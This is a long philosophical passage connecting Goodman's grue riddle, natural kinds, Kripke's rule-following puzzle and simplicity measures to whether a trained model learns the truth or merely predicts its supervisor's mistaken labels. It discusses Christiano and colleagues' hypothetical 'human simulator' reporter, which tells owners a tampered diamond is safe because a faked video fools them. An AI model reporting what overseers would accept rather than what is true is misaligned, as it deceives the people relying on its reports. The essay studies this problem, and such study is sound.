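Goodman justifies his rule the way he thinks we justify the rules of deduction, by adjusting rules and accepted inferences to each other. The rule that any generalization gains support from its instances led to the prediction that some emeralds are blue, so Goodman restricted the rule to entrenched predicates. We can also reject an inference to keep a rule. A gambler who has seen five reds in a row may feel sure that black is due, but he should give up that inference if he is unwilling to give up the rule that spins of the wheel are independent. Once the rules and the accepted inferences agree, Goodman thinks neither needs further justification. Philosophers later called this method reflective equilibrium.

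Most people want a justification to explain why certain inductions are acceptable. Dorst separates this task from that of saying which inductions are acceptable, and he observes that for Goodman, saying which are acceptable is the only real task. The rule "Use only projectible predicates" is accurate but not good enough, because we would have to know which inductions are acceptable before we could apply it. Entrenchment seems to avoid this circle, because we can check how people have used a word without first deciding whether their predictions were reasonable.

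The best argument for entrenchment is that its competitors seem to rely on it. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that "green" is projectible because a single picture in one pigment can represent green things at any time, whereas a picture of grue things would need green paint for some times and blue for others. Goodman replied that a patch of black-and-white cross-hatching could represent "grue" at all times. The objection that nobody represents colours that way appeals to custom, in which case we might as well appeal directly to the custom of using "green".

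Dorst shows how the same reply might work against Frank Jackson's very different 1975 proposal. Jackson noticed that the emeralds in our sample would still have been green if nobody had examined them before t, but they would not have been grue. He argued that we should not project a property that depends in this way on how we obtained our sample. Philosophers usually decide what would have happened by considering the possible situation most similar to the actual one. By our ordinary standard of similarity, the emeralds in that situation are green. Someone who grew up speaking of "grue" and "bleen" might use a standard by which they are grue. Jackson's test therefore gives the result he wants only if we use our ordinary standard.

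This argument shows that we have to state any criterion in words we understand in the customary way, but not that custom makes the criterion a good one. Dorst also doubts that it proves that "green" and "grue" differ only in their history. Reinterpreting words in the same way would seem to show that any two objects share all their features.

Goodman never claimed that entrenched predicates lead to true predictions. He says in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that the emeralds may turn out to be grue after all. Whether a projection is legitimate now cannot depend on facts that nobody has yet been able to determine. An engineer who wants correct answers from a student could therefore use the theory to show that the student has generalized reasonably, but not that its answers are right.

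We also cannot use the entrenchment rule to show that the rule will hold in the future. Dorst defines a hypothesis as "protoprojectible" if it is projectible before a certain date or unprojectible after it. Until that date, the same evidence equally supports the claim that well-entrenched hypotheses are projectible and the claim that they are protoprojectible. "Projectible" has the longer record of use, but choosing it for that reason already relies on the entrenchment rule.

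### What the training text entrenches

If we treat the text that Burns and colleagues' student models were pretrained on as a record of past projections, truth has a very long record. Engineers predict that bridges will hold, doctors predict that fevers will pass, and saying that a bridge will hold amounts to saying that it is true that it will, even when nobody uses the word "true". "The label that this small language model would give" has almost no record. Goodman's rule would therefore favour truth over that concept, provided that no false label had already violated the hypothesis that the labels are true. This fits Burns and colleagues' suggestion that their students may have had no existing representation of how a small model errs.

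When the supervisor is human, the rival predicate is much closer to "true" in entrenchment. Novelists, pollsters, advertisers and lawyers all write about what people believe and predict what people will believe next, so "what people believe" is well entrenched too. A predicate about one particular annotator's judgements has little record of past use, so "true" should override it. But "what an educated person would say" has a long record, as "true" does, and under Goodman's rule we can't project either predicate unless one is much better entrenched.

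It is also unclear how to count projections. Goodman wanted to count only actual projections, so a sentence reporting that people once believed the sun circled the Earth should add nothing to the record of "what people believe". Dorst points out that Goodman admitted this distinction was inexact and seemed to drop it in his reply to Barker and Achinstein. Training a network to predict text doesn't enforce the distinction. The network will continue a medieval treatise on medicine more accurately if it predicts what the author believed about the four humours than if it predicts what is true about disease. Pretraining may therefore strengthen "what people believe" more than a count of human projections would suggest.

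### Which class past uses of "true" selected

Counting past uses of a word helps only if we know which class the word picked out. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a puzzle, inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein, that makes this hard to establish. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic says that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5, because by "plus" she used to mean "quus":

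x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past sums fit both functions. She might reply that she was following a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But she has also applied "count" to only finitely many heaps, so Kripke's sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret the words of any further rule she cites in the same way, and concludes that no fact about her past made it true that she meant addition.

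Kripke noted that Goodman seems to take for granted which things "green" and "grue" apply to. Dorst develops this into an objection to entrenchment. A child learns "green" when her parents point to a Christmas tree, a lawn and perhaps an emerald, but all of these are also grue. Her parents could describe what they mean, but the description would use other words with the same problem. They might rely on parents and children naturally sorting things alike, but Goodman rejected that explanation. By Goodman's own arguments, we cannot tell whether past speakers were entrenching the class of green things or the class of grue things.

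Goodman could answer that every inquiry must take something as clear, and that our speaking the same language is clear enough. Dorst replies that Goodman's reasons for doubting which classes matter in nature apply equally to which classes other people have in mind, so Goodman cannot consistently doubt the first and trust the second. Dorst argues that relying on each person's own record of use does not help either. A record of use must be a record of using something in particular, and if "green" and "grue" differed only in their histories, nothing would have made a person's earlier uses count as uses of one and not the other.

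None of this proves that words have no meaning. If Kripke's puzzle has a solution, some fact makes it true that people mean green and not grue. But Dorst points out that this fact would already distinguish the two predicates, so entrenchment would no longer be needed to distinguish them. We would still have to ask why green is the predicate to project.

The rival meaning of "true", "what speakers would accept", is much less strange than quus. If people had applied the word only within their competence, every use would fit both the ordinary meaning and the rival. But they have also applied it outside their competence, where they have called their mistakes true. For centuries, physicians said it was true that bloodletting cured fevers. Such uses fit the rival meaning better than the ordinary one.

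The record also contains retractions, however. People say "we thought it was true, but it wasn't", which would make little sense if "true" meant whatever the speakers accepted at the time. Retractions are therefore good evidence against that reading, which is the simplest rival. But people retract a claim only after finding out that it was wrong, so the record still fits another rival, "what people would accept after looking into it thoroughly". This rival differs from the truth only on questions that no human investigation would settle correctly. Christiano and colleagues' improved supervisors led to the same kind of rival.

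A network could have learned the rule for "what people would accept" from its training text even if every author who used the word "true" meant the truth. The argument that "true" obviously means true, since otherwise we could not state the problem, may settle what the word means in English, but it does not settle which rule the network has learned.

### Counterexamples and the charge of luck

In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, Kahane (1965) argued that the theory does not adequately solve the riddle. He offered one kind of counterexample against the whole theory and another against vital parts of it. Examples from physics and the gemologist's notebook can illustrate both kinds.

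In Newton's physics, the momentum of a body is its mass times its velocity. In relativity, it is that product divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 300 metres per second, the two formulas differ by about one part in two trillion, but at 90% of the speed of light the relativistic value is more than twice the Newtonian one. Before anyone had measured very fast particles, nobody could tell which formula was right by observing moving bodies. Goodman's rule would have favoured the Newtonian formula because it had been in use for two centuries, even though it is wrong.

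A defender of entrenchment can reply that, without other evidence, it would have been reasonable to trust the older formula. Physicists' measurements of fast electrons then violated the formula, and Goodman's rule discards violated hypotheses at the first step, however well entrenched they are. This is a good reply for physics, where people can make the measurement. But if nobody can check the answers to some kind of question, an entrenched mistake could survive indefinitely.

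The requirement that a hypothesis be unviolated also means that a single error can rule a hypothesis out. If the gemologist mistakes one green emerald for a blue one in bad light, that rules out "all emeralds are green", just as a single wrong label rules out the truth concept. The natural repair is to allow hypotheses about frequencies, such as "at least 99% of emeralds are green". For labels, the corresponding hypothesis might be "at least 90% of these labels are correct". But that is compatible with "every label is what the supervisor would say", so entrenchment gives no reason to reject either, and the student still does not know which labels are wrong.

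The more common complaint is that entrenchment is a matter of luck. Our ancestors happened to speak of "green", and if they had spoken of "grue" instead, the theory would endorse "grue". Goodman accepted much of this. Dorst quotes him as attributing our use of some predicates over others to "chance choices sanctified by habit". Goodman also denied that evolution had given people the right sense of similarity. But he thought critics who called this luck wrongly assumed that certain predicates were the right ones all along and that we were fortunate to hit on them, whereas in his view the entrenched predicates became the right ones by becoming entrenched.

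The record contains successes as well as repetitions. These successes give a reason for the record, but they do not remove the need for a preference. Anyone who had projected a version of "grue" with a date in 1900 would have been wrong about the emeralds first examined after that date. Every such predicate whose date has passed has failed in this way, while "green" has kept working. But to expect the next version of "grue" to fail too, we have to project the failures of the earlier ones, and "such predicates fail if their date is before t" fits those failures equally well.

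The appeal to past success is even weaker for a student whose answers go beyond what humans can judge. People learned to rely on "true" mostly in areas where they could eventually discover their mistakes. In those areas, their record of success would look the same whether they had learned the concept of truth or the concept of "what people would accept after thorough investigation".

### When nobody can judge the answers

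Mutual adjustment needs particular inferences that people are willing to accept or reject. If the student answers 62 for 27 + 45, an engineer can reject the answer and conclude that the student has learned the wrong rule. But if the student has written a million lines of code and says that the code is safe, people may be unable to accept or reject that answer, and the process then has nothing to adjust. "Report what is true" and "report what a human would conclude" both agree with every judgement that people have been able to make.

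It would be worse if people judged anyway. In Christiano and colleagues' story of the diamond, the owners watch a faked video and accept the answer "the diamond is safe". A human simulator's rule always agrees with the answers they accept, while an honest reporter keeps giving answers they reject. Adjusting the rule to fit the accepted answers would lead the owners away from honesty.

Goodman's method allows a firmly held rule to overturn particular judgements. The owners are surely committed to the rule that a report about the diamond should not change merely because someone has tampered with the camera. If they discovered the tampering, they would keep the rule and no longer accept the answer "safe". An overhypothesis might also extend a reporter's good record on questions the owners can check to questions they cannot. But the owners can use their rule to correct a particular answer only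 if they know that the camera has been tampered with, and the faked video hides the tampering from them.

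## Natural categories as the ground for the preference

Goodman thought that "green" became the right predicate to project because people kept projecting it. Many of his critics think people came to rely on "green" because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. Philosophers call a category that matches a real division in the world a natural kind. The chemical elements are the standard example, since one sample of gold is a good guide to the density and melting point of every other sample. If these critics are right, a student's preference for the truth concept could rest on how the world is divided, regardless of what anyone has predicted in the past.

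### Quine on innate similarity

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine defended a view of this kind in his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969). He began with Hempel's puzzle about ravens. A black raven supports "all ravens are black". That is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, should support it too. Yet a leaf doesn't seem to be evidence about ravens. Quine answered that "raven" and "black" are projectible while "non-raven" and "non-black" are not, because ravens are alike, whereas non-ravens include leaves, teapots and rivers. He treated grue the same way. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones, since one of the grue ones may be green and the other blue.

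Quine thought that part of our standard of similarity must be innate. If a trainer rewards an animal for responding to a red circle, the animal will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such an ordering, every new stimulus would be equally like every old one, and the animal could never form a habit. Quine used natural selection to explain why the innate standard fits the world well enough for predictions to succeed. Creatures whose sense of similarity misled them about food and predators tended to die before they had offspring.

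Quine thought science could improve on innate similarity. Colour helps an animal find ripe fruit but matters little in physics, and scientists regroup things as they learn more about them. He expected mature sciences to gradually abandon the everyday notion of similarity and use whatever classes appear in their most successful theories.

### Lewis's natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis made naturalness independent of anyone's sense of similarity. For any collection of things, however mixed, there is the property of belonging to it. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis held that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. Mass and charge are plausible examples. Things that share such a property really are alike, and the perfectly natural properties together are enough to describe the world completely. Other properties are natural to some degree, and the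 longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones have to be, the less natural they are.

Defining "green" in terms of physics would take a long definition, and defining "grue" would take a longer one, because it would also need a definition of "blue" and a date. This lets Lewis answer Goodman's point that "green" and "grue" can each be defined from the other. The definitions have to start from properties such as charge, so it does not matter which colour words a speaker learned first.

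Lewis also applied naturalness to Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus". Someone's past sums may fit both functions, but addition is more natural, and Lewis thought this helps to make it the one she means. He applied the same reasoning to beliefs. If a person's behaviour fits both the belief that emeralds are green and the belief that they are grue, then on his view we should interpret her as believing that they are green.

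The theory's weakness is that Lewis was willing to take naturalness as an unexplained basic fact. A speaker of the grue language could insist that her predicates are the natural ones, and no observation before t would refute her. Lewis can point out that physicists use charge in their theories and nothing like grue. But many other theories would fit their measurements equally well, and the physicists chose among these theories using the kind of preference in question.

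### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed in 1990 that natural properties form convex regions in a conceptual space (Scorzato, 2025, *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*). A conceptual space is like a graph whose axes are qualities such as hue, brightness or size. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as it does in a disc but not always in a crescent.

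A two-axis graph is enough to show how grue fails. One axis is a stone's hue, measured by wavelength, with blue below 495 nanometres and green above. The other is the day someone first examines the stone.

| Stone | Hue | First examined | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 530 | 2 days before t | yes | yes |
| B | 515 | 1 day after t | yes | no |
| C | 470 | 10 days after t | no | yes |

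Stone B lies a quarter of the way along the straight line from A to C. A and C are both grue but B is not, so grue is not convex. Grue occupies two separate blocks on the graph, green before t and blue afterwards. Green is a single band across all dates, so any point between two green points is also green. Gärdenfors used the altered definition, on which a stone changes colour at t, but Scorzato points out that the argument also works for Goodman's original.

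A speaker of the grue language could redraw the graph, replacing hue with an axis that matches it before t and swaps blue with green afterwards. Grue would then be a single band and green would split in two. Gärdenfors's criterion therefore depends on the right axes, which he took largely from human perception.

Scorzato tries to choose the axes by what people can measure directly. We have much less choice about what we can measure than about which words to treat as basic. Suppose an instrument measures a green stone's colour at about time t, with a small margin of error for both colour and time. On the ordinary graph, the possible values fill one box. In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits, because the stone is grue if measured just before t and bleen if measured just after. Scorzato assumes that a single direct measurement never gives a split result. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 degrees,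 but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Someone could build a grue detector from a colour sensor and a clock, but its results would split. A detector that gave unsplit results with the same precision would have to respond to some quantity unknown to current physics.

Scorzato does not think that convexity alone solves the riddle. Requiring it of every concept would exclude some that physicists need but cannot measure, such as the wave function of a quark. It would also allow a theory made of a crude rule and a long list of exceptions, such as "ordinary addition, except for these forty sums", if each item on the list was convex. He therefore adds a measure of the length of a theory's assumptions, which is a form of the appeal to simplicity.

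### The truth concept and the patchwork

Suppose a supervisor labels animals as mammals or non-mammals. She labels dogs, mice, trout and sparrows correctly but labels whales and bats as non-mammals. The truth concept is "mammal". Mammals have hair, feed their young on milk and have three small bones in each middle ear because they inherited these features from common ancestors. The animals the supervisor labels as non-mammals share no comparable set of inherited features, so what a student learns about how trout breathe will mislead it about whales.

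This gives a well-informed student a reason to prefer the truth that doesn't depend on the labels. The distinction between mammals and other animals helps predict anatomy, reproduction and ancestry, while the supervisor's distinction helps predict little besides her labels. A student that has learned some zoology from its training text probably already represents the distinction between mammals and other animals, and a few labels could be enough to pick it out, as Burns and colleagues hoped. On this view, "mammal, unless it is a whale or a bat" is a patchwork of facts and mistakes, much like grue.

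The argument applies better to some tasks than to others. Legislators put together the rules for tax-deductible expenses over decades, so the correct answers form a patchwork too, and an amateur's mistaken version of the rules may be neater. It is also doubtful that "true" is a natural category, since a true statement about whales and a true statement about sums have little in common apart from being true. The argument supports learning "mammal" in one task and "correct sum" in another, but it gives less support to a general policy of answering truthfully.

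### Mistakes can be natural too

The supervisor had reasons for her mistakes. Whales live in the sea and have fins and streamlined bodies, and bats fly. Whales lie close to sharks on a graph of body shape and habitat, where "finned animals that live in the sea" is a much more compact region than "mammals", which stretches from mice to whales. An innate sense of similarity would group the animals much as she does. Her concept may therefore be the more natural one by both Quine's innate standard and Gärdenfors's convexity. The same may be true of the simpler rule "never carry".

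A defender of natural kinds can answer that whales belong with mammals rather than fish because common descent is a deeper similarity than shape. But people learned that whales are mammals by dissecting them and comparing them with other animals. When people cannot investigate a question well enough to correct their first grouping, they have no deeper similarity to appeal to.

A model that learns to predict human text also benefits from representing human error as a category of its own. It predicts a text better if it represents what the author believed, as with the medieval treatise on medicine. Common misconceptions recur across millions of documents, so representing them helps with many predictions, just as representing "mammal" does. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argued that pretraining on human text probably makes human-like representations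 available to shape a model's preferences and personas. He was discussing the motives of AI systems and did not mention labelling errors, but the same reasoning suggests that representations of typical human mistakes are available too.

For mistakes that people have recognized and written about, a model that represents a belief as a mistake probably must also represent the fact that the believer got wrong. But a student that represents both the belief and the fact can answer with either, and the naturalness of "mammal" does not determine which answer training will reward.

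### Buckner's deeper riddle

Human judgements of naturalness may also exclude categories that work. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues this from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed or altered to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

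Researchers at first thought such errors came from accidents in the training data. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2019. They altered photographs until a network misclassified them, then used the network's wrong answers as labels, so a picture that people saw as a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary photographs. They also made a set of training images without the features that people cannot recognize. Networks trained on this set were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. The removed features were therefore useful for telling real cats from real dogs.

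Buckner argues that these results reopen Goodman's riddle. Quine gave a practical reason to trust our sense of similarity, but he did not show that predicates outside it fail to project. The first version of AlphaFold, a deep learning system that predicts how proteins fold, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner suggests that such systems may rely on patterns spread across a whole protein chain that people cannot grasp. Such a category could look as contrived as grue to a human and still give better predictions than any familiar one. So an engineer who rejected a student's rule because it looked like a patchwork might be rejecting the truth concept.

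But a feature can be useful without being a real feature of the thing under study. Buckner calls such features artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of where the light came from, but its shape depends on the lens. Buckner used to get the visual disturbance of a migraine when he cycled through a certain forest in sunshine. It was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not part of the forest. A fallible label is similar because it depends partly on the animal and partly on the supervisor.

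Buckner recommends separating artifacts from real features by finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether different methods find the same feature, and intervening. Treating the migraine, for instance, would change nothing in the forest, and a biology lesson would change the supervisor's labels for whales but not the whales. Carlsmith adds, more practically, that image classifiers are alien in the sense that they make mistakes no human would make, yet they still generalize fairly well to unfamiliar images.

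### The convergence hypothesis

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and treats inputs with similar lists as similar. If many different networks arrived at the same categories, those categories would be less likely to be artifacts of any one network. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that this is happening, and that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

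Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with the language model and counted how many of the ten matched. The score is the average fraction that matched. More capable language models scored higher with vision models, but the highest scores reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance alone would give about 0.01 for a set of 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

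They also offered a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Under certain assumptions, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations a and b approaches, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If a and b each occur in 10% of cases, they should coincide in 1% by chance. If they coincide in 4%, that is four times the chance rate, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one description, the pictures would coincide as often as the descriptions, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities. In one test, Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from images as from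 text, and it resembled the arrangement that people perceive. This is mild evidence that our colour categories are more than a habit of speech, though engineers design cameras to suit human colour vision, so the images may already reflect how people see.

Later researchers have disputed how much convergence there is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Models that represent each item with a longer list of numbers tend to look more similar by chance, and models with more layers offer more pairs of layers to compare, from which researchers report the best match. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of items between models and counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. After the correction, scores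 that compare all the similarities at once largely stopped rising with model size, but scores based on shared neighbours still rose. Larger models increasingly placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not become much more alike.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argued that even the shared neighbours show only coarse agreement. Both models may pick out the same car in a small collection because nothing is closer, but in a large one the vision model might choose a car in the same pose while the language model chooses a caption that names the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and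 language stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Among the 55 language models they tested, recent ones with better reasoning scores no longer matched vision models more closely, although the trend partly continued for two tests of general language ability.

In the most recent comparison, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the dispute to measures of different strength. Using ten neighbours in a larger collection compares the models over shorter distances, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from the change of scale. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because it adjusts the best match over many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity still grew with model size. They conclude that it remains an open question whether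 models converge on one overall structure.

### What convergence would show about truth

Models can agree for several reasons besides a common reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained settings were more similar to one another than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Gröger and colleagues found that a model's size inflates this measure, among others, so the exact figures should be read with caution, but the result shows that high similarity does not require any knowledge of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures do not establish that two models represent the same thing unless we also have an account of what makes a structure represent one thing and not another.

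Shared data matters most when labels are fallible, because language models that all train on text by people who make the same mistakes could converge on those mistakes as well as the facts. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, without removing them. Their mathematical argument also assumes that each description corresponds to exactly one event, but a false sentence may not correspond to any event.

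Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence, because a vision network can be trained without human descriptions. If a network that had never seen a caption grouped whales with cows, it could not have copied the grouping from a textbook. But the agreement researchers have found so far is coarse, and a supervisor's errors often concern fine distinctions. Even complete convergence would not settle the choice between Christiano and colleagues' two reporters, since the direct translator and the human simulator could both use the same accurate representation of the diamond.

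### Why a learner should project natural categories

Even if "green" is natural and "grue" is not, it does not follow that a learner ought to project "green". The unexamined emeralds could still be blue, in which case "green" would give the wrong prediction.

Natural selection could not have favoured green over a version of grue whose date, t, is still to come. Until t, an animal that sorted things by grue would find the same food, and leave as many offspring, as one that sorted them by green. Quine accepted that he was not justifying induction. He used science to explain why our predictions tend to succeed, and he denied that philosophers have any firmer place outside science from which to judge it. Buckner describes the result as a defeasible justification, available to people who already accept evolutionary biology.

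Lewis can say that favouring natural properties is part of being reasonable, so someone who projected "grue" would be making a mistake whatever colour later emeralds turned out to be. But this, like Goodman's theory, is an account of which predictions are reasonable, not of which will be true.

Other philosophers, including Richard Boyd and Hilary Kornblith, argue that the properties of a natural kind occur together because something causes them to. Copper conducts electricity because of the arrangement of its electrons, so another piece with the same arrangement should conduct too. This explains why one sample can be enough, which neither entrenchment nor innate similarity explains. But it still assumes that the cause will keep working as before, and Hume's question applies to that assumption too. Scorzato replies that a solution to Goodman's riddle need not answer Hume. He says it only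 has to give a general rule for which theories scientists treat as legitimate. Demanding future success brings back Hume's problem, which Scorzato does not expect anyone to solve.

Even if we set Hume's question aside, the appeal to causes supports more than the truth concept, because people's mistakes also have lasting causes, such as limited memory, misleading appearances and bad teaching. A supervisor who has called every whale so far a non-mammal will probably do the same with the next one, and a student that predicts this is projecting a real regularity. The existence of natural kinds therefore does not determine whether the student should use this regularity or the facts about whales when it answers the engineers' questions.

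## Simplicity as the ground for the preference

A student needs only a definition of "mammal" to answer correctly, but to predict the answers of the supervisor who thinks whales are not mammals, it seems to need a list of her mistakes as well. Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, would then favour the truth concept. This argument needs a measure of simplicity by which the truth concept is simpler, but it does not depend on how people have used words or on how the world is divided.

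### What the errors add

One standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that carries out a rule. We can build a program for the supervisor's labels, s, from a program for the correct labels, y, and a program that identifies her errors, e. The combined program flips the correct label wherever she errs, so:

K(s) ≤ K(y) + K(e) + c

Here c is the small additional length needed to join the two programs. The inequality gives only an upper bound on K(s), since a much shorter program might produce her labels without computing the correct ones. Because y = s XOR e, the same reasoning gives K(y) ≤ K(s) + K(e) + c. The two complexities therefore differ by at most K(e) + c, and either can be smaller. For the supervisor who never carries, K(s) is probably smaller, since a program for ordinary addition has to keep track of the carry.

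The argument works much better for random errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 labels out of 1,000, so a rule that reproduces every label needs about 282 bits just to identify the wrong ones. Those bits don't help predict new labels, and a learner that can treat some labels as noise gains nothing by memorizing the wrong ones.

Mistakes that follow a pattern have short descriptions. At eight bits per character, the words "whale or bat" take 96 bits, however many whales and bats the supervisor labels. Suppose a learner halves a rule's initial probability for each extra bit of length, so that the truth concept starts with a 96-bit advantage over the supervisor concept. If the learner assumes that 10% of labels are wrong at random, each mislabelled whale or bat removes about 3.17 bits of that advantage, and the thirty-first puts the supervisor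 concept ahead.

### Length depends on the language

A rule's length also depends on the language in which we write it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the problem with arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19, so every number is between 0 and 18. An unknown function gives 4 for the input 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and we want its value at 0. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, but this rule fits too:

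f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At each observed input one of the brackets is zero, so the two rules agree. At 0 the brackets multiply to −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so the cubic rule gives 9 where the obvious rule gives 0. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three observations, and equally many of them give each possible value at 0.

Statisticians have reason to trust straight lines here because the family of rules ax + b has only 361 members, and a small family is less likely to fit the data by accident. But the cubic belongs to an equally small family, x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That family looks rigged, because whoever chose its first two terms had already seen the data. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that once we set aside our existing preference for lines, nothing formal separates the two families. Each does well if it contains the true function and badly if the other one does. "Prefer polynomials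 of low degree" is not a good general rule either, since it fails for a function as simple as rounding down to the nearest ten.

We can make the two rules as symmetric as "green" and "grue". Write y for the function's output, and let z = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), so that z equals y at the three observed inputs. In terms of z, the cubic rule becomes z = x, and the obvious rule becomes z = x − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). Someone who had always recorded z instead of y would find the cubic rule short and the obvious rule contrived.

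Any preference among hypotheses can be described as a preference for simplicity, given a suitable code. Suppose a learner gives one hypothesis a probability of 1/8 and another a probability of 1/1,024. Under a code that names the first in 3 bits and the second in 10, the learner favours the shorter hypothesis. Likewise, a language with a single word for "what this supervisor would say" would make the supervisor concept very short.

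### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction that uses every possible program instead of choosing one. If a computer reads its program from a series of coin flips, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs are more likely. To predict the next observation, Solomonoff induction takes all the programs whose output matches the observations so far and weights each by this probability. If only two programs matched, one of 10 bits predicting "green" and one of 13 bits predicting "blue", the odds for green would be 8 to 1.

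No real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no program can determine in general whether another program will ever produce its next output. But as an ideal, it would have a strong guarantee on its log loss, which is 1 bit for an outcome the predictor gave a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and so on. Over a sequence of any length, its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of that predictor's program.

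The method still needs a programming language. An interpreter, a program that translates one language into another, lets us run any program from the first language on a computer built for the second. Switching languages can therefore change the length of the shortest program for any rule by at most the length of an interpreter. This limit is loose. Suppose that in one language the truth concept takes 300 bits and the supervisor concept takes 360, and that an interpreter in either direction takes 1,000 bits. Switching to the other language could easily reverse their order. Only a difference of more than 2,000 bits would be certain to survive the switch, because each length could change by up to 1,000 bits.

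A defender of Solomonoff induction can answer that the constant stays fixed while the evidence grows, so even if a poor choice of language puts the right hypothesis 1,000 bits behind, enough observations will make up the difference. This works when the observations favour the right hypothesis, but the emeralds examined before t do not favour "green", and the supervisor's labels never favour the truth concept. The guarantee covers prediction of the sequence the learner sees, and if that sequence consists of the supervisor's labels, a learner that predicts her mistakes satisfies it.

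### Simplicity relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a rule's length relative to an information vantage point, meaning all the information the learner already has, instead of looking for the one correct language. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out, shorter as a compressed file, and shorter still as a command that downloads it. For someone who knows where to find a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

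In their formal version, the computer can consult a store of existing information, q, while it runs a program. If q contains a better programming language, a short program can look it up and use it, so the choice of the original computer matters much less. They then compare Solomonoff induction that uses q with any other predictor, whose code they call p, on any data x. Apart from a constant that depends only on the computer:

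loss of Solomonoff induction using q − loss of p ≤ MI(p : x), given q

The term on the right is the algorithmic mutual information between the predictor and the data, which is roughly how many bits shorter the description of x becomes when we can use p as well as q. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already contains information about the data that q lacks, such as next year's sports results. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create such information.

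This gives them a way to distinguish the line from the cubic. After the first observation, that 4 goes to 4, we can easily write a program that selects f(x) = x. We cannot pick out the cubic as easily until we have seen all three observations, because its formula contains them. But the person who always recorded z could say the same about the cubic. The approach has something in common with Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, since what people have used before is easy to find in their records. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no realistic alternative would be much better, not that the resulting predictions will be accurate.

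If the student was pretrained on a large amount of text, q includes what it learned from that text. The relevant length is then the number of bits needed to pick out a concept the student already has. "Mammal" may need very few bits, but "what most people believe about whales" may also need very few.

How closely real networks follow any such rule is also uncertain. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Training that picked settings at random would therefore tend to find simpler functions. It remains open whether this extends to short programs in general and to the training methods engineers use.

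### Fixing the language by measurement

Luigi Scorzato, whose account of green as a convex region also included a measure of length, wants a standard of simplicity that depends less on the learner. He aims to rule out a trick that makes every theory equally short. The trick is to rearrange each of a theory's equations so that one side is zero, then square the other sides and add them up. The total is zero exactly when all the equations hold. If we call this total Ξ, the whole theory can be written as "Ξ = 0". Every competing theory can be written the same way, with its own Ξ.

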